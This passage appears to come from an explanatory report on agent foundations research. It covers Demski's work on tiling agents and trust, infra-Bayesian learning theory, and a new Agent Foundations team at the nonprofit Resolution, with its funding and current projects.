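Demski said in 2024 that he would continue working on "tiling agents", the study of when an agent that can rewrite itself will preserve certain properties, and more broadly of when one intelligent system can trust another. This research led to the theorems about UDT in *Understanding Trust* in 2025. Kosoy and others have continued to develop infra-Bayesian learning theory, including the work on bandits from 2024 to 2026.

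Jeremy Gillen's *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* (2026) announced a group made up of Gillen, Demski, Eisenstat, Garrabrant and Kaarel Hänni, several of whom had worked together on MIRI's team. Resolution is a new nonprofit whose people include researchers from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team and from the research organization Timaeus. It plans to automate much of its research. Its *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* reports substantial philanthropic funding.

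Gillen says the team joined partly to find out whether AI can speed up its work, though he isn't sure how much it will help. Like MIRI's leaders, he thinks that such research is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligent AI arrives soon, and that efforts to delay it are generally more important. He describes the team as continuing the tradition that produced UDT and FDT. He mentions current projects on how minds form concepts, when agents can trust one another, and better foundations for game theory. He doesn't mention one on a theory of logical counterfactuals, although the project on trust builds on the work on UDT in *Understanding Trust*.
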